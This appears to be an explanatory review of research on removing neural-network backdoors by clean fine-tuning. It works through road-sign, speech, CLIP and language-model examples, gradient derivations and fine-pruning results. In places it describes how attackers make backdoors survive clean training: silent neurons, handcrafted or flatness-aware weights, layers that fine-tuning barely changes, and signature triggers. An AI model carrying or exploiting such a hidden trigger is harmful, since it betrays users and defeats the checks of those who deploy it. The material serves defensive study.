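# Removing backdoors by fine-tuning on clean data, and why strong trigger signals may resist it

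## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and how removal is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when a particular trigger is present in its input. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a word or a condition. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe two stages of the attack. An attacker plants an exploit during training, and the trigger invokes it once the model is in use. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository, or pays another company to train one, runs some risk of receiving a backdoor with it.

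A common remedy for backdoors is clean fine-tuning, in which the recipient trains the suspect model a little further on clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger. Researchers disagree about whether this removes backdoors and whether a strong trigger signal makes them harder to remove.

### A road-sign classifier with a sticker as its trigger

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and an attacker wants it to label any stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Attackers usually do this by poisoning the training data. They add the yellow square and a false label to some of the training photographs, and the model learns to associate the two while it learns to classify the other signs.

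In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored classifier on photographs of American road signs. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing a square trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a version trained on clean data. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

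Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code and direct edits to the model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because a buyer checks the model on photographs held back from training, and none of them contains the yellow square that acts as the trigger. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They concluded that "validation testing alone is not sufficient".

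### What the defender has and lacks

The defender here receives the finished model, can change its weights, and has a small clean dataset, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption in the literature. The size of that dataset varies. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large set of standardised tests, allows fine-tuning defences 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes.

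*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) specifies that the defender in this setting does not know the trigger. The defender also does not know the target (the answer the attacker wants) or whether the model has a backdoor. The defender usually has no clean copy of the model to compare it with, and a defender who had one could use that copy instead.

Training a replacement from scratch would eliminate the backdoor, but it would require the long training time the defender was trying to avoid. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch could take more than six days.

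### How training changes a weight

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common function in image classifiers is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

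Suppose one neuron in the sign classifier responds to yellow squares. (The figures here are invented.) On an ordinary photograph of a stop sign, the neuron's sum is −1, so its activation is 0. With the sticker on the sign, the sum and the activation are both 3. A weight of 2 connects this neuron to the score for "speed limit", so the sticker adds 3 × 2 = 6 to that score.

These raw final scores, one for each class, are the logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the ordinary photograph produces logits of 4 for stop, 1 for warning and 0 for speed limit, softmax gives "stop" a probability of 94%. If the sticker then raises the speed-limit logit from 0 to 6, the probability of "speed limit" goes from about 2% to 88%.

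A push of just over 4 would have changed the answer, and the surplus of about 2 is the trigger margin. The neuron and the weights that carry the signal from the sticker to the changed output form the hidden channel. It is a silent channel if its activation on clean data is zero or nearly zero. Any small activation on clean data is leakage.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The stop sign at 94% has a loss of 0.07; at 10% it would have been 2.3. The gradient then gives, for each weight, how steeply the average loss over a batch of examples rises as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a short distance in the opposite direction:

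$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Each step subtracts the learning rate (η) times the gradient (*g*) from the weight *w*. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 1.995. Training repeats this step many times, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Under this rule, a weight with a gradient of zero doesn't change.

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero by a small fraction of its own size:

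$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull, which acts even when the gradient is zero. With λ at 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes only 1/200,000 of the weight.

Clean fine-tuning follows this same procedure but starts from the suspect model's weights instead of random ones, usually with a smaller learning rate. It computes the loss only on clean data, which contains no triggered examples.

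### Two measurements, one of them hidden from the defender

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test examples that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

For the sign classifier, a researcher would add the sticker to test photographs of stop signs and warning signs and count how many the model labels as speed limits. Photographs that already show speed limits are excluded, because a model without a backdoor would give them that label anyway. *SAGE* (2026), a study of cleaning poisoned training sets, does the same by using only the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class.

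Computing an attack success rate requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender has only clean accuracy to go by, and clean accuracy can recover while the backdoor stays. Here is how that might look for the sign classifier, again with made-up figures, on 3,000 test photographs split evenly among the three classes:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
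|---|---|---|
| As received | 85% (2,550 of 3,000) | 99% (1,980 of 2,000) |
| After 1 epoch of clean fine-tuning | 90% (2,700 of 3,000) | 99% (1,980 of 2,000) |
| After 20 epochs | 91% (2,730 of 3,000) | 98% (1,960 of 2,000) |

The defender can fill in the middle column and would reasonably think the repair had worked.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier on about 500 clean images. Its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in one epoch, close to the 80.2% it had before the backdoor was added, but the attack success rate stayed above 99% through all 20 epochs. They describe this effect as "a false sense of security".

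A defender who measures only clean accuracy may be unable to tell whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. In their traffic-sign model, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.9% to 85.7%, but the attack success rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.1%. Any wrong label counted as a success in the traffic-sign test, which makes the attacker's task easier.

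A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that fine-tuning has repaired anything. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran the same fine-tuning on comparison models trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install a working backdoor. Fine-tuning still raised clean accuracy by about two points in models whose original training had never lowered the learning rate, because it was finishing that training.

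A trigger can sometimes mislead a model that has no backdoor, so an attack success rate of zero is not always the right benchmark for removal. When Choudhary and colleagues applied their triggers to clean models, the rate was 0.3% for the small CIFAR-10 classifier but averaged 28.6% for the same type of network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed when the attack success rate is 5% or less. They add that this threshold needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy, since a defence could meet it by making the model useless. One of the eight defences they tested lowered the comparison models' accuracy by 33 points. Abad and colleagues found that roughly 65% of the defences at AI conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only about 48% with clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were roughly 80% and 39%.

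The attack success rate can fall even when the model's answer is still wrong, for example if fine-tuning leads it to call a stickered stop sign a warning sign. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. All of these scores concern only the known trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other input patterns could still produce the attacker's answer after defences had neutralised the original trigger.

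### Three views and the questions that divide them

Experiments on removing backdoors by fine-tuning have had mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, found that further fine-tuning erased the backdoor in some cases, partly removed it in others and left it in place in others. Results can differ even for one kind of backdoor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with a patch trigger in two set-ups, which differed in the network and the share of poisoned data, among other things. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all 11 runs of one set-up and in 1 of 8 runs of the other.

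Three views of clean fine-tuning compete to make sense of results like these:

- The erasure view is that continued training on clean data overwrites a backdoor, because the weights move and no new example reinforces the hidden behaviour.
- The silent-channel view is that clean fine-tuning cannot change a hidden channel that clean data never activates, because the loss gives its weights no gradient.
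- The strong-signal view is that a backdoor becomes harder to remove as its trigger produces a larger and more distinct signal inside the network.

Liu and colleagues set out the silent-channel argument in 2018. The strong-signal view draws on *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), in which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited weights directly to create backdoors that they wanted to survive fine-tuning. They combined a wide activation separation, meaning that a neuron's activations on triggered inputs lie far from those on clean inputs, with clean activations close to zero.

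A neuron can have a strong trigger signal without being silent on clean data, and the two views then give different predictions. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0 on clean photographs and 3 on stickered ones, and another has activations of 0.5 and 10. The second has the stronger trigger signal, so on the strong-signal view it should be harder to remove. But clean data activates it, so the silent-channel argument applies only to the first.

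Apart from weight decay, each update changes a weight only by the learning rate times the gradient. Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor therefore depends largely on how much gradient reaches the hidden channel. A channel that is completely silent on clean data would receive no gradient, but leakage lets some through.

The direction of that gradient also matters. A clean example could push a channel's weights down, leave the trigger's effect mostly unchanged, or even strengthen that effect. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that match images with text, analyzes this using the angle between the gradient on clean data and the gradient on triggered data. It gives conditions under which a small fine-tuning step on clean data does not reduce the attack success rate.

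It remains unclear whether a defender who does not know the trigger can add gradient that clean data fails to supply. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, since it would amount to retraining the network from scratch, but they did not say how much is needed.

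## The case that ordinary fine-tuning erases backdoors

The neurons that detect a backdoor's trigger take their input from earlier neurons that also help the model recognise ordinary inputs. On the erasure view, clean fine-tuning works because it adjusts those earlier neurons, which damages the backdoor as a side effect.

The road-sign classifier shows how this could happen (the figures are again invented). Suppose its sticker neuron doubles the activation of an earlier "yellow" neuron and subtracts 1. When the yellow square is present, the yellow neuron's activation is 2, so the sticker neuron's activation is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Warning signs are a duller yellow, so the yellow neuron's activation on them is only 0.4. The sticker neuron's sum is then 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which is negative, so its activation is 0.

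Clean photographs never activate the sticker neuron, but fine-tuning on them still adjusts the yellow neuron, which helps to identify warning signs. If the yellow neuron's activation on the sticker falls from 2 to 1.2, the sticker neuron's activation falls to 1.4, and the push towards "speed limit" falls from 6 to 2.8. Changing the answer takes a push of just over 4, so the model classifies the sign as a stop sign again.

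The same kind of update could have raised the yellow neuron's response and strengthened the backdoor. The reply is that nothing in the clean loss rewards keeping the backdoor. If an update harms the recognition of warning signs, the loss rises and later updates repair the harm, but harm to the backdoor leaves the clean loss unchanged, so later updates don't repair it. Over a long run, the damage to the backdoor should accumulate.

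Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure it by how far the model's outputs move on test inputs for the old skill:

$$\Delta = \sum_{x} \big(f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x)\big)^2$$

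Here *f* is the model's output before or after the new training. A defender wants this sum to be large on triggered inputs and close to zero on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues count a backdoor as completely removed only if the purified model matches, on both kinds of input, a model that never had the backdoor.

If the erasure view is right, removal should improve with more training steps, higher learning rates, and more overlap between the features used by the trigger and those used by clean data. *Context is the Key* (2024), a study of backdoors in image-processing transformers, makes the strongest form of the claim about steps, that fine-tuning removes any backdoor if it continues for long enough. Even Hong and colleagues, who built backdoors to resist fine-tuning, concede this. But it is of little use to a defender with limited time and data. In the *Context is the Key* experiments, fine-tuning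 removed the backdoor from simple tasks such as erasing rain from photographs, but not from semantic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel.

### Backdoors fade when their weights move

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, blended the weights of a backdoored image classifier with those of its fine-tuned version in varying proportions and tested each blend. As the share of fine-tuned weights grew, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on clean data stayed level.

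The researchers then trained backdoors with later fine-tuning in mind, and these backdoors survived it. The gradients on clean data stayed small throughout fine-tuning, so the weights changed little. This fits forgetting as the mechanism that removes backdoors, but it also means that an attacker can design a backdoor to avoid being forgotten.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 10.8% for backdoors in parts of the model that fine-tuning changes heavily, and 95.3% for those in parts that it barely changes.

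*Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) reports a similar contrast for an image transformer with a backdoor in its encoder, the part that turns an image into features. Fine-tuning the whole model brought the attack success rate to 0%. Fine-tuning only the last three layers left it at 100%, and LoRA, which uses less compute by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights, had the same result. Clean accuracy was about 98% in all three cases.

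Backdoors also tend to fade when the new training data differs from the old. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) tested three well-known backdoors in an image classifier that then learned new classes, and none persisted. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a classifier of German road signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, while a handcrafted backdoor, the type Hong and colleagues had designed to survive, disappeared after one epoch. Only a backdoor built into the network's architecture lasted, since fine-tuning does not alter the architecture.

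### Hardware-triggered backdoors

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest backdoor removal on record. The trigger is the type of graphics chip the model runs on, rather than a pattern in the input. The model gives one answer for a chosen image on one type of chip and a different answer on another.

Chips can produce different results for the same calculation because they store numbers with limited precision and add them in different orders, which changes the rounding. For one calculation whose exact answer is 1, Möller and colleagues got about 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences almost never affect a prediction, but an attacker can alter the model so that the two leading classes are almost exactly tied for a chosen image, and rounding then determines which class the model predicts. This worked in at least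 94% of attempts for almost every pair of chips at full precision.

To test removal, Möller and colleagues took the backdoors that had worked and fine-tuned the models on random batches of 256 clean ImageNet photographs, with a learning rate of 0.0001. These are the shares of backdoors that still worked:

| Model | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 5.98% | 2.24% | 0.62% |
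| ResNet-18 | 0.34% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.00% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

A single fine-tuning step removed at least 94% of these backdoors because their trigger margin is almost zero. Suppose the top two logits are 5.000001 and 5.000000 on one chip, and another chip's rounding reverses their order. If a clean update shifts either logit by 0.001, that shift is much larger than the rounding difference, so both chips give the same answer. The update doesn't need to target the backdoor, since almost any change to the weights will separate the two logits enough.

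Changes that involve no training also break these backdoors. When Möller and colleagues ran the models partly at lower precision, only about 10% to 25% still worked. Their test also counts a backdoor as removed once the two chips produce the same label, even if that label is wrong. The fine-tuning result is good evidence that clean updates disturb whatever depends on the same weights, but it is little evidence about backdoors in which a sticker pushes a logit well past the point where the answer changes.

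### Speaker-activated backdoors

A more demanding test uses a person's ordinary voice as the trigger, with no added sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built speech models that transcribe most people normally but output a fixed phrase when one particular person speaks.

This trigger, the target speaker's voice, overlaps heavily with normal features. Speech models retain information about who is speaking even though a transcript doesn't need it. A simple classifier on the encoder's final layer could tell the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. On the erasure view, fine-tuning on clean speech should therefore disturb the backdoor and remove it easily.

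Krčo and colleagues tested two models. Whisper-medium converts speech to text, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B is a language model that accepts audio directly. Each had a backdoor for the actor Dev Patel or the actor Naomi Watts. The fine-tuning data came from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings that neither model had met during the attack, or from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, with or without the target's own recordings. The table gives attack success rates:

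| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without target | After VoxCeleb with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

The Whisper results fit the erasure view. Fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, which is speech from an unrelated setting, left at most 2.3%, so the defender needed no recordings of the target. For Qwen, the same data lowered the average only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The last column uses recordings of the target, whose voice is the trigger, so it isn't strictly clean fine-tuning. It trains the model on triggered inputs with correct transcripts, which a defender who doesn't know the target could supply only by luck.

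Krčo and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning may not reliably remove such backdoors from language models that accept audio. They say the cause of the difference between Patel and Watts is unclear and that identifying it would require testing more target speakers. They don't explain why Qwen's backdoor resisted removal more than Whisper's. They also don't report the learning rate or how much clean audio they used, so the two models may not have been fine-tuned comparably.

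The overlap prediction implies that a backdoor that sometimes fires on other people's speech should be easier to remove, because it causes errors on clean data that fine-tuning should correct. Qwen's Watts backdoor fired on 5.0% of clips from other speakers and its Patel backdoor on 2.5%, compared with 0.6% and 0.0% for Whisper. Qwen's Watts backdoor was nevertheless the hardest of the four to remove. This is the opposite of what the prediction implies, though four cases can't establish a pattern.

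### Large learning rates

If forgetting depends on how far the weights move, a larger learning rate should speed it up. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that Kurita and colleagues observed this in language models in 2020, and it repeated the test on BERT, an early language model. People usually fine-tune BERT with learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005. At 0.00002 every backdoor in the test worked, but at 0.00007 two older types succeeded on fewer than half of the triggered inputs. A newer type, which the researchers had designed to last, survived until the rate was too high for the model to learn its task properly.

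Sha, He and colleagues (2022) made the boldest version of the claim in the title of their paper, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They distinguished between adapting a model to a new task and cleaning it for the task it already performs. For new tasks, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network often sufficed. In one backdoored encoder, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7% in a single epoch.

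Removing a backdoor was harder when the model kept its original task. In a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a faint pattern blended into the whole image, the attack success rate was still 97.8% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. Over 100 epochs, backdoors remained at a rate of 0.0001 and gradually faded at 0.001. At 0.1 they were gone within one epoch, but accuracy on clean data fell.

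Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again, then repeats the cycle with a much lower peak. The high rates are meant to erase the backdoor and the low rates to restore accuracy. On the blended trigger, it cut the attack success rate to about 8% and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%.

The main experiments favored the defender by providing a clean copy of the entire training set. The method still worked in most cases with 20% of that data, but with 10%, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the blended trigger succeeded 95.4% of the time. BackdoorBench allows half that number, 2,500 images. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors even with 10% of the data, but it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1% in the blended-trigger model.

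Sha and colleagues had also poisoned 10% of the training data in every attack. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied that share. Using constant learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, they found that ordinary fine-tuning worked when 10% or 20% of the data was poisoned, but failed against most attacks at 5% or less. With 1% poisoned, a patch trigger still succeeded 99.83% of the time. Across eight tests with 1% or 0.5% poisoned, the average attack success rate fell only from 89.9% to 74.4%, and clean accuracy fell by two points. Min and colleagues showed that a moderately higher learning rate is not enough when the attacker poisons little of the data, but they did not refute super-fine-tuning itself, because they did not test the schedule that peaks at 0.1.

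Ordinary fine-tuning may fail to remove a backdoor because it hardly changes the model's weights. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes an analysis in which ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the size of a model's weights. The researchers suspected that the model was stuck in a local minimum, a low point of the loss that small steps cannot leave.

The learning rate that removes a backdoor without ruining the model can fall within a narrow range. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tried four rates in the fine-tuning stage of a larger defence. A rate of 0.1 badly damaged clean accuracy, while 0.001 gave the best accuracy but failed against some strong attacks. The best compromise was 0.01. A defender who can measure only clean accuracy cannot make this comparison.

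Other models lose little accuracy. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored language model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of words. After 25 epochs at learning rates up to 0.00003, the attack success rate was still at least 99%. At 0.0001 it was 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with a lot, while clean accuracy stayed at 99% or 100%. The higher learning rate clearly helped, but a little weight decay did worse than none on 100 test examples, which suggests that chance also played a part.

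Fine-tuning away a backdoor did much more damage to the general knowledge of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. The attack success rate of a patch trigger fell from 84.5% to 13.7%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 51.4%.

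### Whether overlap helps removal

The evidence on overlap is the most divided. Min and colleagues examined the features their classifiers computed just before the final layer. With 10% of the data poisoned, triggered images formed their own cluster, and fine-tuning removed the backdoor. With 1% poisoned, triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the target class, and fine-tuning failed. Min and colleagues attribute the failure to this mixing, whereas under the erasure view it should make the backdoor easier to remove.

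In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the backdoor and the model's normal abilities occupied largely separate directions in the space of possible weights. When they knew the trigger, they could estimate the backdoor's direction and subtract it, which removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of clean accuracy. Earlier research had suggested that this separation is stronger in larger models. After clean fine-tuning, the patch trigger's attack success rate was 58.0% in a larger CLIP model and 13.7% in the smaller one. This fits the erasure view, which predicts that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor less effectively when the backdoor overlaps less with the model's normal abilities.

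The two results can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Min and colleagues looked at whether triggered and clean images produce similar activations. Abdelraheem and colleagues looked at whether the two behaviours depend on the same changes to the weights. The forgetting argument is about the weights, so their CLIP result bears on it more directly.

Shared weights can also protect a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) took a language model with a backdoor in its sentiment classification and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming. Sentiment accuracy dropped to 81% and the attack success rate to 67%. With clean sentiment examples mixed into that training, accuracy was 87.8% and the attack success rate was 100%. This is an extreme case, because the attack had been optimised so that clean training would support it, but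 it counts against the assumption that clean data can't help a backdoor survive.

Cleaning may also remove less of a backdoor than a low attack success rate suggests. After Sha and colleagues cleaned a CIFAR-10 classifier, two epochs of poisoned training restored the same backdoor, whereas a model that had never had the backdoor took seven to learn it. Zhu and colleagues found that brief retraining with a few poisoned samples raised the attack success rate back above 80% in most of the models they had purified with more elaborate defences. The same retraining had much less effect on clean models.

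## The case that clean data cannot change a silent channel

Clean fine-tuning can damage a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition. The silent-channel view applies to the backdoor's other weights, which get no gradient if clean data never activates their neurons.

A single neuron is enough to derive this and to see what happens when the channel leaks a little.

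### The gradient on one neuron

Let *t* be 1 if the trigger is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. A hidden neuron multiplies *t* by a weight *w*, adds a bias *b* and applies a ReLU:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(wt + b)$$

An output weight *v* connects this activation to the logit of the attacker's target class, so the neuron adds *vh* to that logit.

The gradients start from the error δ, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the target logit rises. In a softmax classifier, the error is the probability that the model gives to the target class, minus 1 if that class is the correct answer. If the model gives a clean stop sign a 2% chance of being a speed limit, the error on "speed limit" is 0.02. The chain rule then gives the gradient on each weight while the neuron is on, meaning that *wt* + *b* is above zero:

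$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \delta h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta v t$$

When the neuron is off, *h* is 0, so the gradient on *v* is 0. The gradients on *b* and *w* pass back through *v* and then through the ReLU, which is flat below zero, so they are 0 too. This holds however large the error and the weights are.

The gradient on *w* also contains *t* as a factor, and *t* is always 0 on clean data. Even when the neuron leaks, clean data can therefore change only *b* and *v*, not *w*.

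Suppose *w* is 4, *b* is 0.1 and *v* is 5 (invented figures again). On clean inputs the activation is 0.1, which adds 0.5 to the target logit. On triggered inputs it is 4.1, which adds 20.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a clean error of 0.02, each step lowers the bias by 0.1 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.01. The output weight hardly moves, since its first step is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

| Steps of clean training | Bias | Added to target logit, clean input | Added to target logit, triggered input |
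|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.0 |
| 11 | −0.01 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0 | 19.9 |

After about ten steps the bias drops below zero, the neuron goes silent on clean data, and all the updates stop. The backdoor remains, because the neuron still supplies a push of nearly 20 when the trigger is present. In the road-sign classifier, a push of just over 4 was enough to change the answer.

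The example keeps the error fixed at 0.02. In a real run, the error would shrink along with the leak, so the leak would take longer to close. Weight decay would also keep slowly shrinking the weights after the gradient vanished.

A bigger simplification is treating *t* as given. In a deep network, earlier neurons compute *t*, and clean training may weaken their response to the trigger, as the erasure view predicts. The derivation shows only that clean data cannot change the silent neuron's own weights, so the signal reaching that neuron could still change.

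### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues noticed in their road-sign experiments that triggered inputs activate neurons that are dormant on clean ones. Liu and colleagues later found the same in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser, and argued that fine-tuning often fails because these neurons receive gradients close to zero. But a defender who does not know the trigger can still locate them by looking for neurons that are dormant on clean data. Liu and colleagues' method, fine-pruning, deletes the dormant neurons first and then fine-tunes what is left.

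For the pruning half, the defender runs clean images through the model and records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, until clean accuracy falls too far. Liu and colleagues describe three phases:

- The earliest deletions make no difference, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs.
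- Further deletions remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls.
- Eventually the deletions reach neurons that clean inputs need, and clean accuracy falls.

Pruning alone, stopped at an accuracy drop of just over 4%, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate fell sharply only after pruning had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell when this fall happens.

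The fine-tuning half restores accuracy lost to pruning. It is also meant to handle an attacker who expects pruning. Liu and colleagues built backdoors that used the same neurons as ordinary recognition, and pruning alone failed against them. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell. But neurons that clean data activates do receive gradient, so fine-tuning should be able to change them. The table shows attack success rates for both types of backdoor:

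| Model | Neurons used by the backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Mostly separate | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Spoken digits | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and it lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in the models with separate neurons. This is good evidence for the method, but the fine-tuning results give only mixed support to the theory behind it.

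If silence protects a backdoor, fine-tuning alone should work better when the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition. It did for traffic signs, but it worked slightly worse for spoken digits. The face recogniser fits the theory least well. Liu and colleagues could clearly see separate backdoor neurons in its last convolutional layer, yet fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely.

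They do not explain this result. The neurons may not have been fully silent, since a neuron with a low average activation can still activate on a few clean images. Or fine-tuning may have changed the earlier layers that feed those neurons.

### Later tests of the method

Liu and colleagues did not claim a guarantee. They tested only convolutional networks with ReLUs, and they warned that an attacker might choose starting weights near a local minimum of the clean loss that still contains the backdoor. Fine-tuning would then converge to that minimum.

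*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) later found something similar. It fine-tuned models with four different backdoors on all the clean data available, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure. The models often stayed in what it calls a "backdoor region", where the loss on the attacker's task remains low. The paper concludes that a defender should push the model further from its starting weights.

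*BAN* (2024) attributes such failures to a silent channel, meaning that clean data does not activate the backdoor. But a model can also stay backdoored for other reasons. *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, reports that models often converge back to the backdoored behaviour during clean fine-tuning. Its method disturbs the weights before fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues had suggested, then reverses some of the updates to neurons it links to the backdoor. If clean training can rebuild a disturbed backdoor, some gradient from the clean data must reach it, so that channel cannot be completely silent.

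Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested fine-pruning more broadly in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They used six kinds of backdoor in an 18-layer image classifier, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rates of four of the six backdoors to below 3%. On a set of German road signs, three of the six still succeeded at least 97% of the time, and the average success rate was 65%. The patch trigger from Gu and colleagues' work still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all three datasets.

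Iwahana and colleagues attribute such failures to picking the wrong neurons. A researcher who has the trigger can measure how much each neuron's activation changes when it appears. They found that the neurons chosen by existing defences, which don't have access to the trigger, often match this measure poorly. A neuron may respond strongly to a trigger and also be active on clean data, so a search for inactive neurons will miss it.

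The patch trigger that survived fine-pruning is also a problem for the silent-channel view. Fine-pruning deleted quiet neurons and then trained the rest on clean data, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. The silent-channel view could explain this only if the pruning stopped too early or the silent neurons were in a layer that was not pruned.

Pruning can also do too much damage to the model. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) tested fine-pruning on a backdoor that activates when the operator makes the model unlearn certain training examples. The attack success rate dropped clearly only after the defence had removed many neurons, and by then clean accuracy had fallen substantially.

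### A trigger that clean data cannot contain

In all these experiments, whether a channel was silent depended on which clean images the defender had. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to remove that uncertainty in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model runs a signature check in parallel with its ordinary classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the check determines the model's output. Otherwise, the model outputs the classifier's answer.

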